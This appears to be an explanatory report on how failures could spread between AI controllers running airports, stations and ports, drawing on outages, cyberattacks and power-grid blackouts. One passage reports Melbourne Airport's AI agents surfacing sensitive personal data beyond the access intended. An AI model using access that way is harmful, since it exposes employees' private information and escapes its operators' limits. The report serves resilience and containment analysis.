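# Containing failures across interconnected AI controllers that each manage one airport, station or port

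## What are these AI controllers, and how are they connected?

A site controller is an AI system with authority to direct operations at one airport, railway station or port. It would decide which stand an arriving aircraft takes, which platform stays open when a crowd builds up or which crane unloads which ship, and it would issue the orders itself. No such system is known to run a whole site, but airports and ports are installing parts of one. They already depend on one another, and on railways, for traffic, data, power and software, so an error or a break-in at one site can stop work at others. Containment means keeping the damage at the site where it began.

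No failure is publicly known to have spread between site controllers, so the evidence on containing one comes from related fields: outages at transport sites, blackouts in power grids, mathematical models of networks, and experiments with groups of AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks in several steps). Applying an observation about a power grid to an airport is an inference. Public descriptions of the AI systems now in use are weaker observations, because most come from operators, suppliers and the trade press.

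### The parts of a site controller

A site controller needs five parts: sensors, forecasts, a planner, commands to equipment and human supervisors. At a port, the sensors include cameras, radar and the radio signals in which ships broadcast their position and speed. Forecasting software uses these readings to predict events such as ship arrivals. According to PortNews' *Incheon port cuts vessel arrival forecast errors by 76% using AI*, the arrival times that ships reported over one stretch of water at Incheon in South Korea were off by 18.8 minutes on average. An AI system reduced the error to 4.5 minutes in a five-month trial.

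The planner turns forecasts into a schedule, which is hard because there are too many possible schedules to try them all. Shinkyu Park, an engineer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, points out in Arab News' *How AI could ease congestion at Saudi ports* that 20 ships competing for berths can line up in about 2.4 quintillion orders (20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1), even before counting cranes, storage space or trucks. One method Park describes is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out strategies in a simulated port and gradually learns which ones shorten the waiting.

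Each controller sends the schedule as commands to cranes, vehicles, gates and signs over operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment. Human supervisors watch the result and can change it.

Park's example covers most of this chain. On a Sunday, a model detects that a ship is sailing faster than usual and predicts that it will arrive on Tuesday, about 10 hours early, when two other vessels will need the same berths and the storage yard will be nearly full. The system suggests another berth or sends a vessel a request to slow down. A planner replies that one berth is under maintenance, and within minutes the system revises its suggestion. "The planner still makes the call," Park says. He also warns that experienced staff know safety criteria that they rarely write down, such as which ships should not lie next to a hazardous cargo, which suggests that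 a supervisor contributes knowledge as well as a veto.

### Advice and authority in 2026

The system in Park's example only advises, so it is not a site controller. A workable test of authority is whether the software's output changes anything at the site before a person approves it.

AI controllers that each manage a whole airport mostly do not exist. London Gatwick and its supplier Veovo are developing something close to one, called an Integrated Airport Control System. AviationPros, a trade publication, says the system will bring flight data, passenger flows and transport connections together in a "Virtual Control Room", forecast the effect of changes in weather, flight schedules, baggage handling and rail services, and issue "AI-driven operational recommendations". Veovo's chief executive looks forward to "automated decision-making", but for now the system will not give commands itself.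 Airport Technology's *Gatwick partners with Veovo for integrated airport control* describes a tool that will recommend action through alerts to human staff.

Stand allocation has reached about the same point. SITA, a large IT supplier to airlines and airports, offers software that assigns aircraft to stands and gates. Computer Weekly's *Singapore Changi Airport's 10-second border points to aviation's AI future* reports a trial at Toronto Pearson and a new agreement with Abu Dhabi Airports. Its figures of about 15% less delay and 5–8% less taxi time are industry benchmarks that SITA cites, not measurements from Toronto or Abu Dhabi. In Airport Technology's *Totally optimised GTAA and SITA's stand planning proof of concept*, a SITA spokesperson says the platform "recommends ways to operate the airport more efficiently".

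iTnews' *Melbourne Airport calls in AI agents for incident response* explains that airport staff facing a burst aircraft tyre or a medical emergency can ask an AI agent for the current procedure, and that other staff use agents to draft shift reports. Staff still handle the incidents themselves. Even in this limited role, the agents evidently had more access than the airport intended. They brought up sensitive personal information that employees had shared by accident, and the airport had to rethink what its agents may open.

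The trade press sometimes claims more. International Airport Review writes that agents can start corrective steps before a human operator has noticed a delay forming, but it names no airport where this happens. CAPA - Centre for Aviation's *The intelligent airport revolution* finds an "uncomfortable gap between technological ambition and operational maturity", and notes that fragmented data holds airports back. Thoughtworks' *The real AI project at your airport isn't an AI project* offers a reason: the airport owns its flight database, but airlines, ground handlers and air traffic control all feed a second shared record that none of them fully owns, and the operations plan relies on whatever each party chose to share. Thoughtworks is a consultancy and may have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but it agrees with CAPA's. When airports do let machines act without human approval, the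 tasks tend to be small. Moneycab's *Flughafen Zürich* reports that two staff shuttles at Zurich now drive a fixed route with nobody on board to take over. The route crosses no taxiway, and employees supervise from a control centre.

Container terminals have gone much further. At Phase IV of Shanghai's Yangshan port, a central control system dispatches 29 quay cranes, 121 gantry cranes and 155 automated vehicles, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency* (2026). Operators can steer the cranes from a control centre more than 30 kilometres away. The city calls the system a "smart brain" but doesn't say how much of it is machine learning rather than ordinary scheduling software. Yan (2026), in *International delegation praises Tianjin Port's zero-emission smart terminal*, describes an AI-powered system that directs nearly 100 autonomous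 vehicles at one terminal in Tianjin.

The clearest case of an AI controller with direct authority is the Berth Planning Agent at Qingdao. *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment*, an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that the agent has been in operation since November 2025, and that it draws up the berthing plan and sends instructions straight to port equipment and terminal systems. The article puts the agent's "berthing accuracy" at around 80% without defining the measure, so one plan in five may still need correction. It also says that the agent has reduced the planners' workload, which implies that it has not replaced them.

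Railway stations lag behind, and the three systems described here only give advice. Gupta (2026) reports in *How Indian Railways Is Upgrading Digital Systems With AI* that Indian Railways has software that predicts crowds by station, date and platform and can alert the railway police, who then move staff. The Business Travel Magazine's *LNER tech aims to keep trains on track* (2026) reports that the British operator LNER gives its station staff machine-learning forecasts of delays. Connected Places Catapult describes a tool for recovering from disruption at London Euston, which is a proof of concept for use in a simulation.

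Some official statements sound bolder. Russian Railways calls Chelyabinsk-Glavny a next-generation digital station "with elements of artificial intelligence" and plans 20 like it, but ComNews' *ИИ выходит на пути* (2026) does not report who or what makes the decisions there. Officials at Xiong'an, south of Beijing, said in China Story's *Smart stations care for commuters* (2021) that a "smart brain" operates their station, but that description means little without a list of the decisions it makes. One article, *הנוסעים נותרו המומים* on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, claims outright that AI and robots alone run several stations in Tokyo. It relies on clips from social media and names no railway company, so it is weak evidence.

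AI systems have real authority over single tasks, and at some ports over the machinery of a whole terminal, but nobody has credibly shown one running an entire site. Part of the reason is probably that authority over a site is split among many organisations. According to International Airport Review, turning around one aircraft involves more than 100 tasks and around 70 organisations, and an airport cannot give an AI system powers that belong to its airlines or to air traffic control.

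### Five kinds of link

A site controller would inherit its site's existing connections. Some link it to its peers, which are the other site controllers it exchanges traffic or data with. Others link it to a shared dependency, which is anything that two or more sites need in order to work.

The usual vocabulary for such connections comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which covers power, telecommunications and similar systems and sorts dependencies into four classes. A dependency is physical if one system needs the material output of another, and cyber if it needs information that arrives over a network. It is geographic if one local event, such as a flood or a fire, can affect both systems because they are close together. It is logical if the systems are connected in some other way, often through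 a rule, a market or a human decision. For transport sites, it is more practical to start with five kinds of link and assign each to a class.

Sites depend on each other physically because aircraft, passengers and containers move between them, and a site that cannot send them on fills up. The volumes can be large. Shanghai's port moved more than 100,000 twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU) of containers between ship and rail in January 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Port sets new record in monthly container throughput* (2026).

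Two sites may rely on the same substation, water main or telephone exchange. A site's need for electricity is a physical dependency, and its need for a data line is a cyber dependency. If both sites' power or data cables run through the same trench, the sites also have a geographic dependency.

**Data exchange** belongs to the cyber class of connection. Australia's four busiest airports now run Airport Collaborative Decision Making, a scheme in which the airport, airlines and air traffic control share real-time information, according to Airservices Australia's *Australian Aviation Network Overview June 2026* (2026). Gatwick's departure software has been connected since June 2025 to the EUROCONTROL Network Manager, which balances air traffic across Europe, according to Airport Industry-News' *London Gatwick boosts departure efficiency with Frequentis technology*. Such links let a site prepare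 for trouble elsewhere, but the site may also act on a wrong figure it receives through them.

Controllers at different sites can be connected through shared software or suppliers. Veovo, which is building Gatwick's control system, also supplied Melbourne's new operations platform. Airport Industry-News' *Melbourne Airport launches integrated operations platform* says that Melbourne receives regular updates without major overhauls. Veovo claimed more than 120 airport customers in Runway Girl Network's *Gatwick selects Veovo for passenger-centred future* (2021), but that figure is old and self-reported. Ports are starting to share software too. *Tianjin Port's green solutions go global* (Yan, Guo and Liu, 2026) reports that Tianjin is preparing a dispatch platform for NEOM Port in Saudi Arabia.

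This link doesn't fit the four classes well. Gatwick and Melbourne may never exchange a message, so neither depends on the other in any of the four senses, though each has a cyber dependency on the supplier. The geographic class comes closest, except that the two airports share code instead of a location.

Airports can be connected through a common coordinator even where their own computers are not. An air traffic service is one example, because it decides how many aircraft may head for each airport. Airservices Australia's *Australian Aviation Network Overview November 2025* (2025) records that thunderstorms hit Sydney on four days and Brisbane on five that month, and that the response included ground delay programs. These programs keep aircraft at their departure airports until the destination can receive them, so a storm over Sydney can leave aircraft occupying stands in Melbourne. The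 dependency is logical because it runs through a rule, although data lines carry the instructions. Railways have coordinators too. Thakur's *Railways deploy AI-enabled War Room to manage festive rush at 38 stations* (2026) describes a single Indian control room, with live camera feeds and AI-based systems, that covers all 38 stations.

One organisation can supply more than one kind of link. NATS, the British air traffic service, also sells airports a stand-planning program, which it launched in November 2025 (NATS, 2025). An airport that bought the program could lose both its coordinator and its planner to a single failure at NATS if the two services share computers or staff, but there is no public information on whether they do.

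### An invented region, and five terms

The following example uses invented figures to show how sites are linked. Airport A takes 40 arrivals an hour. Airport B takes 15 and has room for 20. Station S receives 3,000 passengers an hour from A, or 75 for each arriving flight. Port P sends its containers out by rail through S. Each of the four sites has its own site controller.

Airport A is large. If its departures match its arrivals, it handles 80 movements an hour, whereas London Gatwick schedules at most 57 on its single runway in 2026. The region has so little spare capacity that when A closes for an hour, B can take only five of the 40 arriving flights. The other 35 must circle, wait at their departure airports or leave the region. The figures for A and B are made up and are not evidence about any real airport, but the example shows how quickly a neighbour's spare capacity can run out.

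Five terms describe what can go wrong there.

A **fault** is an unintended error or breakdown. For example, a worn sensor at airport A reports an occupied stand as free, and the controller sends an aircraft to it.

A **compromise** occurs when an attacker controls or corrupts a system. For example, someone could steal a technician's password and deliberately make the same stand look free. B and S may be unable to tell this apart from a worn sensor's error from outside, but the difference matters for containment because an attacker may look for another way in after engineers disconnect the affected system.

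A **cascade** is a sequence in which one failure causes others, at the same site or elsewhere. For example, A's baggage system stops for an hour, and several thousand delayed passengers then arrive at S at once. S closes its overcrowded platforms and holds all trains, including the container trains from P, so P's yard fills up.

A **common-cause failure** is the failure of several sites from one cause, without one site passing it to another. A and P buy their planning software from the same company, and a defective update stops both controllers in the same minute. To an outside observer, this looks like a cascade. Cutting the data link between A and P would have interrupted a cascade that used that link, but it would not have prevented this failure.

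A **fault domain** is the set of systems that a single failure can disable. If one substation feeds both A and S, they belong to one fault domain, even though different companies own them and their controllers exchange no data. A site can belong to several fault domains. A would share one with S through the substation and another with P through the software company.

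## How have failures spread between airports, stations and ports so far?

The failures described below began with ordinary software, cables, transformers and malware. No AI controller caused any of them, but they spread along the kinds of link that a site controller would inherit. The incidents were observed, though some accounts are preliminary and others come from the companies involved. The study of flight delays at the end combines records with a model. Applying any of this to site controllers is an inference.

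### A shared coordinator: air traffic control in 2026

On 8 September 2026, a software defect at the British air traffic service NATS disrupted flights at Heathrow, Gatwick, Manchester, Stansted and other airports, even though nothing had broken at the airports themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Air traffic control issue disrupts flights at major UK airports* (2026).

The defect was in the National Airspace System (NAS), which stores flight plans for NATS's control centres and gives each aircraft a "squawk", an identification code that lets controllers match a radar trace to a flight plan. Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* describes how the defect was triggered. At 10:00 somebody made a valid manual request for a code. The NAS paused the request when a more urgent message arrived, as it normally does, but the message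 came in the one millisecond when the request was partway through updating a value. When the NAS resumed the request, the defect corrupted the result, and the corrupted data affected some later updates. The update would have finished normally if the message had come a millisecond earlier or later, so ordinary testing would probably miss the defect.

At 10:02 the link dropped between the NAS and London Area Control, which handles flights mainly above 24,500 feet over England and Wales. In its preliminary report, NATS (2026) describes the disconnection as a built-in protection that localises serious errors. The link came back after 45 seconds, and engineers logged the event and found no hardware fault. The link's return did not show whether the data behind it was sound, though the event could easily have been mistaken for a brief glitch that had fixed itself. According to Eastern Eye, the scale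 of the problem took about two and a half hours to become clear.

The published times after that differ slightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* summarises a report by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the impact of major cyber incidents. The article says all UK departures stopped at 12:45, and that NATS declared a major incident after losing an automated link at 13:32. NATS says its chief executive had already told officials of a major incident at 13:25.

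Controllers in London could still see aircraft on radar and speak to pilots, but they had lost some live flight data. They had to arrange each aircraft's transfer to the next control centre by hand, a job computers normally do. This took more work, so NATS reduced the number of aircraft allowed into each controller's sector by limiting or stopping departures from airports in Britain and abroad. Arrivals then outnumbered departures, airports filled up, and some aircraft already in the air had to divert.

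A fault at one centre led to limits across the country partly because most of the country's traffic passes through that centre. London Area Control handles around 6,500 flights on a typical September day, and NATS expected about 8,000 in total on 8 September. Another reason, according to Eastern Eye, is that NATS had to restart the NAS, which other centres also use. The protective disconnection may well have kept bad data out of the London system, but it could not replace the service that the data supported.

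NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, nearly a quarter fewer than forecast. ABC News' *UK air traffic controller blames a millisecond-software glitch for flight cancellations* (2026) reports more than 2,000 cancellations, but the figure in NATS's report also includes delays and diversions. The Cyber Monitoring Centre counted 1,800 cancellations and estimated that 450,000 passengers had their flights cancelled or delayed by more than two hours.

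The restrictions lasted about six hours, but the backlog of passengers lasted more than two days, partly because the failure had left aircraft in the wrong places, according to Chronicle.lu's *UK flights resume but airports warn of continued disruption* (2026). The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the failure cost the British economy around £33 million and found that almost all of this fell on airlines and other organisations rather than on NATS. A coordinator that bears so little of the cost may have too little incentive to prevent another failure, although NATS also answers to a regulator.

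A smaller failure followed on 21 September, when part of the network at NATS's centre in Prestwick, Scotland, lost its connection. Gulf News' *UK air traffic system hit again* reports delays to more than 140 Ryanair flights, mostly in the north. Mediafax's *Zborurile din Scoția, Irlanda de Nord și nordul Angliei, perturbate* reports that airports south of Manchester, including London's, were largely unaffected. The broken part served the Scottish operation, so its fault domain was regional, whereas the NAS failure less than two weeks earlier had a national one because the NAS supports centres across the country.

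Further findings may change this account. NATS promised a full investigation of the 8 September failure within 60 days. The Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, is reviewing both failures and plans an initial report by the end of January 2027 and a final one by 8 March, according to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026* (2026). Such reviews don't always prevent further failures. In June 2026 the regulator closed the last of 34 recommendations from NATS's 2023 failure, less than three months before an unrelated defect caused the next failure (Aero Corner, 2026).

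In the United States, a fault spread through the communications network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which coordinates national air traffic. On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures at every airport in the country for more than four hours. It was the second nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

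TPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress the trouble began with a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install it on 21 October. He came back on 13 November and forced the change through, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was making the connection unstable. This set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line", which flooded the network with signals.

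Older equipment on the network became unstable under a load of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The disturbance reached 17 of the 22 regional control centres. Enough radio and radar kept working for about 3,500 aircraft in the air to land safely.

Problems appeared at 15:36 Eastern time, and the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop at 15:54 and lifted it at 20:15, according to Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the FAA shut the system down because overloaded routers had begun to send inconsistent information. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, though the ground stop did not cause all the cancellations.

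Bedford blamed the failure on "a bad installation", while L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that 68 devices of the same model were already working, and that L3Harris did not explain why the new one caused so much damage. Perhaps the new router was dangerous only in combination with the faulty line and the older equipment. As a precaution, the FAA switched off the function involved on more than 60 other routers and suspended further installations.

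Freedom Bunker's *Travel Hell Continues* (2026), a weak source, quotes a White House briefing at which a reporter asked whether a new FAA traffic tool using AI had played a part. The homeland security secretary replied, "We're looking at that." The FAA and L3Harris later gave explanations involving the router and the network, not the tool.

In Britain, software cut a link within minutes of the first error, while in the United States the flood reached most of the control centres before the FAA shut the system down. Both countries still had to stop departures nationwide. Containing a technical fault evidently does not stop its effects from spreading if every site still needs the service that has stopped.

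### A shared supplier: the attack on Collins Aerospace

Several airports can also lose the same software at once. MUSE, made by the American company Collins Aerospace, lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. Late on 19 September 2025, a ransomware attack disabled it at several European airports. Ransomware is malware that locks files or computers until the victim pays. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the attack used ransomware.

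The airports did not infect one another, so this was a common-cause failure. RTX, Collins's parent company, told American securities regulators that the affected systems ran on networks specific to each customer, outside RTX's corporate network.

The effects differed widely, and Brussels was the worst affected of the large airports. Its staff checked passengers in by hand, and the airport asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of its 276 departures on Monday 22 September. Berlin also switched to manual check-in and had long queues and delays, but it avoided cancellations on that scale. At Heathrow most flights went ahead, and the BBC reported that British Airways kept operating on a backup system while other airlines struggled. Dublin reported a small impact and used manual procedures for some airlines. Münster/Osnabrück, a small airport in north-western Germany, reportedly switched to its own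 system in about 30 minutes.

The most likely explanation for these differences is that some airports and airlines had a backup system ready to use, as British Airways and Münster/Osnabrück apparently did. Manual check-in also keeps passengers moving, but far more slowly, so the number of passengers per desk matters. A small airport can manage with paper for longer than a hub can, and an airport where most people check in on their phones is disrupted less when its desks fail. These explanations are inferences from press reports, which do not give comparable figures for the five airports. Münster/Osnabrück's quick recovery may be due as much to its small size as to its preparation.

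Recovery at the supplier was also difficult. According to an internal Heathrow memo described by the BBC, the attack might have corrupted more than 1,000 computers, and staff would have to repair most of them in person. The memo also said that Collins had rebuilt and restarted its systems before discovering that the attackers were still inside. After an attack, unlike after an ordinary fault, a system that works again is not necessarily safe to reconnect.

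### A shared utility: the Heathrow substation fire

Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The substation lost its supply, which cut power to more than 60,000 homes and businesses. Heathrow closed for most of the next day, disrupting more than 1,300 flights and the journeys of about 270,000 passengers.

In one of two official reviews, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, traced the fire to a bushing, an insulated part that carries high-voltage current into a transformer. Its final report of July 2025 found that moisture had most likely entered the bushing and caused a short circuit. Tests had found a high moisture level in July 2018, but the grid company did not act on the result as its own guidance required.

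This substation fed only one of Heathrow's three supply points, and the other two still had power. However, NESO found that the airport's internal network was set up so that losing any one of the three would cut power to critical systems. Engineers could move the load to the other supply points, but this took hours, and staff then had to restart and check the airport's systems. Backup generators could keep essential safety equipment running, but they could not power the whole airport.

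The other review, which Heathrow commissioned from its board member Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary, concluded that closing the airport was right. A partial opening would have put passengers into terminals without dependable power or safety systems. For containment, the airport's slowness in changing its supply matters more than the decision to close. Heathrow nominally had three supplies, but for the first several hours it had no usable substitute for the one that failed.

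The power failure was confined to west London, but its effects spread further because about 120 aircraft were already on their way to Heathrow when it closed. They had to turn back or land elsewhere, where they took up stands and crews that other flights needed. A failure that starts in a shared utility can therefore spread through traffic to sites that still have power.

### A company network: NotPetya at Maersk

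The clearest example of a compromise spreading between sites within one company comes from the ports of the shipping company Maersk. In June 2017, attackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments later attributed the attack to the Russian military. Maersk was probably not a target, but a computer in its Ukrainian office had the program installed.

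NotPetya spread from there without human help. It used a flaw in Windows to break into computers that lacked a security update, and it collected passwords from the memory of infected machines to log in to others. It then made each computer unusable. Greenberg (2018) reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* that Maersk's staff took more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and that the malware had done most of its damage by then.

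The attack disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, from New Jersey to Mumbai. Staff could no longer tell what was in each container or which lorry should collect it, and lorries queued outside closed gates, although the cranes were undamaged. Maersk estimated its losses at $250–300 million. Its chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

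Maersk's recovery nearly took much longer. About 150 servers held the company's directory of users and their access rights, and each copied its data to the others. This protected Maersk against losing any one server, but NotPetya destroyed almost all of them at once. Greenberg reports that a single intact copy remained, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected that office before the malware arrived. Staff carried the data to Britain and rebuilt the network from it.

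That copy survived because it happened to be disconnected. Backups that stay connected to one another protect against a broken machine but do little against something that spreads through the connection. Maersk is an imperfect comparison for AI controllers, because its terminals shared one owner and one office network, while the airports and ports of a region usually belong to different companies. Terminals under one operator, such as several ports that use the same dispatch platform, would resemble Maersk more closely.

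### Railway radio in northern Germany

On the morning of 8 October 2022, trains stopped across much of northern Germany for about three hours. Somebody had cut communication cables in Berlin and in Herne, a city in the Ruhr more than 400 kilometres away. Germany's transport minister said at the time that the cuts were clearly deliberate.

The cables carried GSM-R, the digital radio system that train drivers and controllers use to speak to each other. Either set of cables could have kept the service going alone, but the two cuts disabled both the main system and its backup. Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, stopped the trains because it could not run them safely without radio. Stations in Hamburg, Bremen and Hanover lost their long-distance services even though their tracks and platforms were undamaged. Traffic resumed after technicians restored the radio connection.

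The distance between the cables would have protected the railway from a flood or a careless digger, but much less from people who knew, or happened to find, both routes. A design that survives any single fault can still fail when it is compromised or sabotaged, because an attacker can choose two points that would almost never fail together by accident.

A fire in July 2025 had a more limited effect than the cuts of 2022. It damaged cables beside the line between Düsseldorf and Duisburg, one of the busiest in Germany, and police treated it as arson. The line closed, but Deutsche Bahn could divert some long-distance trains because the fire had closed only one route. The 2022 cuts had disabled a service that every route in the region needed.

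### Moving traffic: how delay spreads

Most trouble that passes between airports is ordinary delay. An aircraft arrives late, so the next flight leaves late. Fleurquin, Ramasco and Eguíluz (2013), in *Systemic delay propagation in the US airport network*, measured how far such delays travel, using records of about 6.5 million US domestic flights linking 305 airports in 2010.

The researchers called an airport congested when its departures averaged more than 29 minutes late, the average delay of all late flights that year. If flights connected two congested airports, they placed both in the same cluster. The size of the largest cluster measured how far congestion had spread on a given day. On good days that cluster contained only a few airports, and on the worst days around a hundred.

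The records show that delays occurred together, but not that one airport's delay caused another's, since a single storm might have slowed both. The researchers therefore built a simulation in which aircraft followed the real schedules and delays could spread in three ways. An aircraft that arrived late could leave late on its next flight. A flight could wait for passengers or crew from another flight. An airport could receive more aircraft than it could handle, so they had to queue.

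A late aircraft can delay its own later flights one after another, whereas waiting for its connecting passengers or crew can delay several other flights at once. Suppose an aircraft is due at airport B at 10:00 and due to leave at 10:45, and needs at least 30 minutes on the ground. If it arrives 40 minutes late, at 10:40, it can leave at 11:10, only 25 minutes late, because the schedule contained 15 minutes of slack. If three other flights at B are waiting for passengers or crew from this aircraft, they may also leave late, although their own aircraft were ready on time.

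The simulation reproduced the patterns of spread in the records, and passengers and crews changing flights contributed more to them than any other factor within the system. It also suggested that the network runs a real risk of widespread delay even without an exceptional storm or breakdown. These results come from a model in which the researchers assigned connections at random among flights of the same airline, because the records did not show which passengers or crews changed flights. The data are from 2010, and airlines have changed their schedules since.

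There is little doubt that late aircraft carry delays from one airport to the next, which helps explain why disruption in Britain and the United States in 2026 lasted so much longer than the technical failures. Engineers could restore a data link in hours, but airlines still had to return aircraft and crews to where the next day's schedule needed them. Disconnecting two airports' computers would not stop delays from spreading this way. Spare minutes in the schedule, spare stands and standby crews absorb them. A site controller that removed all idle time to improve its own results could leave other sites more exposed when its own site is disrupted.

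## What do power-grid blackouts show about how cascades spread and stop?

Power-grid cascades are among the best documented of any network. Instruments record voltage and frequency many times a second, and after a large blackout an official panel gathers the records and publishes its findings. The sequence of events is therefore observed, sometimes to the millisecond, but the explanations rest partly on simulations. Applying these findings to site controllers is an inference.

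### How a grid defends itself

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match demand at every moment. Across most of mainland Europe, the large generators turn in step (in synchronism), and the current alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz). If generation falls short of demand, the generators slow down and this frequency drops across the whole grid. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies more locally and can be too high in one province and normal in the next.

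Under the N-1 rule, operators run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any one of its N components. Suppose, with invented figures, that three identical lines supply a city and that each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If the city needs 180 MW, each line carries 60. When one line fails, the other two carry 90 each and the city keeps its power. If the city needed 210 MW, the two remaining lines would have to carry 105 each, and both would fail too. Three such lines can therefore safely supply only 200 MW, two-thirds of their combined capacity. With only two lines, the safe limit would be 100 MW, or half their combined capacity.

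The rule covers one loss at a time, so after a failure operators have to rearrange the flows before another occurs. The invented region of airports A and B is far from meeting this rule, because B could take only a few of A's flights if A closed.

A protective relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one piece of equipment and disconnects ("trips") that equipment when the reading passes a set limit. This can save a transformer from burning out. The relay reacts in a fraction of a second, but usually only to conditions at its own location, regardless of how the disconnection affects the rest of the grid.

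If the frequency keeps falling, automatic load shedding cuts off blocks of customers so that demand matches the remaining generation. Islanding splits the grid into parts that can each run alone. A part with too little generation then has to cut demand, and a part with too much has to cut generation.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, which affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. They classed the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

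About half an hour earlier, power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid, in two episodes of three to five minutes. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing Spain's exports. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) counts ten reconnected high-voltage lines. The swings stopped, but spreading less power over more lines raised the voltage.

A power line's load affects the voltage around it through reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it.

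Spain's wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power, but the rules at the time made them do so in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a hypothetical solar plant that absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb 10 units at 50 MW and none after disconnecting. Each plant that tripped therefore raised the voltage, both because it stopped absorbing reactive power and because the lines that had carried its output were more lightly loaded. The higher voltage could then trip the next plant.

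In the minute before the first large trip, about 500 MW of large renewable generation reduced its output and the voltage began to rise at many points, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The table combines ENTSO-E's sequence with finer timings from the trade magazine Modern Power Systems.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW |
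| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and then France trip |
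| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

The first four rows add up to a shortfall of 2,535 MW. Spain went on to lose about ten times as much demand, 25,638 MW according to the trade site Digital Substation.

Many relays disconnected plants too readily. When the Granada transformer tripped, the overvoltage was on its lower-voltage side. Its 400-kilovolt (kV) side was at 417.9 kV, within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV. The panel found that some plants were set to trip at voltages below the required level and others tripped at once instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable rules.

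Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kV and some generators had to stay connected only up to that level. Operators had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but switched them by hand. About 58% of this capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

Spain's grid satisfied the N-1 rule on the morning of the blackout, according to Digital Substation. The rule covers the loss of one component at a time, but the first losses created the conditions for the next ones. Many plants also followed the same reactive-power rule, so they all responded to a fall in output in the same unhelpful way.

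The feedback between voltage and trips is well supported, but the cause of many individual trips remains unknown. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel's warnings that plant owners could not supply some fault records, and that some clocks did not agree closely enough to establish the exact order of events.

### Why load shedding failed and the rest of Europe kept its power

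As generation disappeared, the frequency in Spain and Portugal fell and automatic load shedding began disconnecting customers. The panel concluded that the load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, and the main problem was high voltage. Homes and factories also absorb reactive power and draw current through the lines, both of which hold the voltage down. Bialek explains that disconnecting them therefore raised the voltage further and tripped more generators, which lowered the frequency again.

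EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says that shedding demand when the frequency falls can sometimes raise voltage that is already too high. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and have an interest in who is blamed, but on this point it agrees with Bialek and the panel's diagram of causes. It is harder to say how much the shedding added to the collapse, because so many events happened within about three seconds.

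The panel also simulated changes that might have helped. In these simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

The failure was also too fast for the official scale that classifies grid incidents. According to a passage of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it recorded the total blackout in Spain but not the high voltage that led to it.

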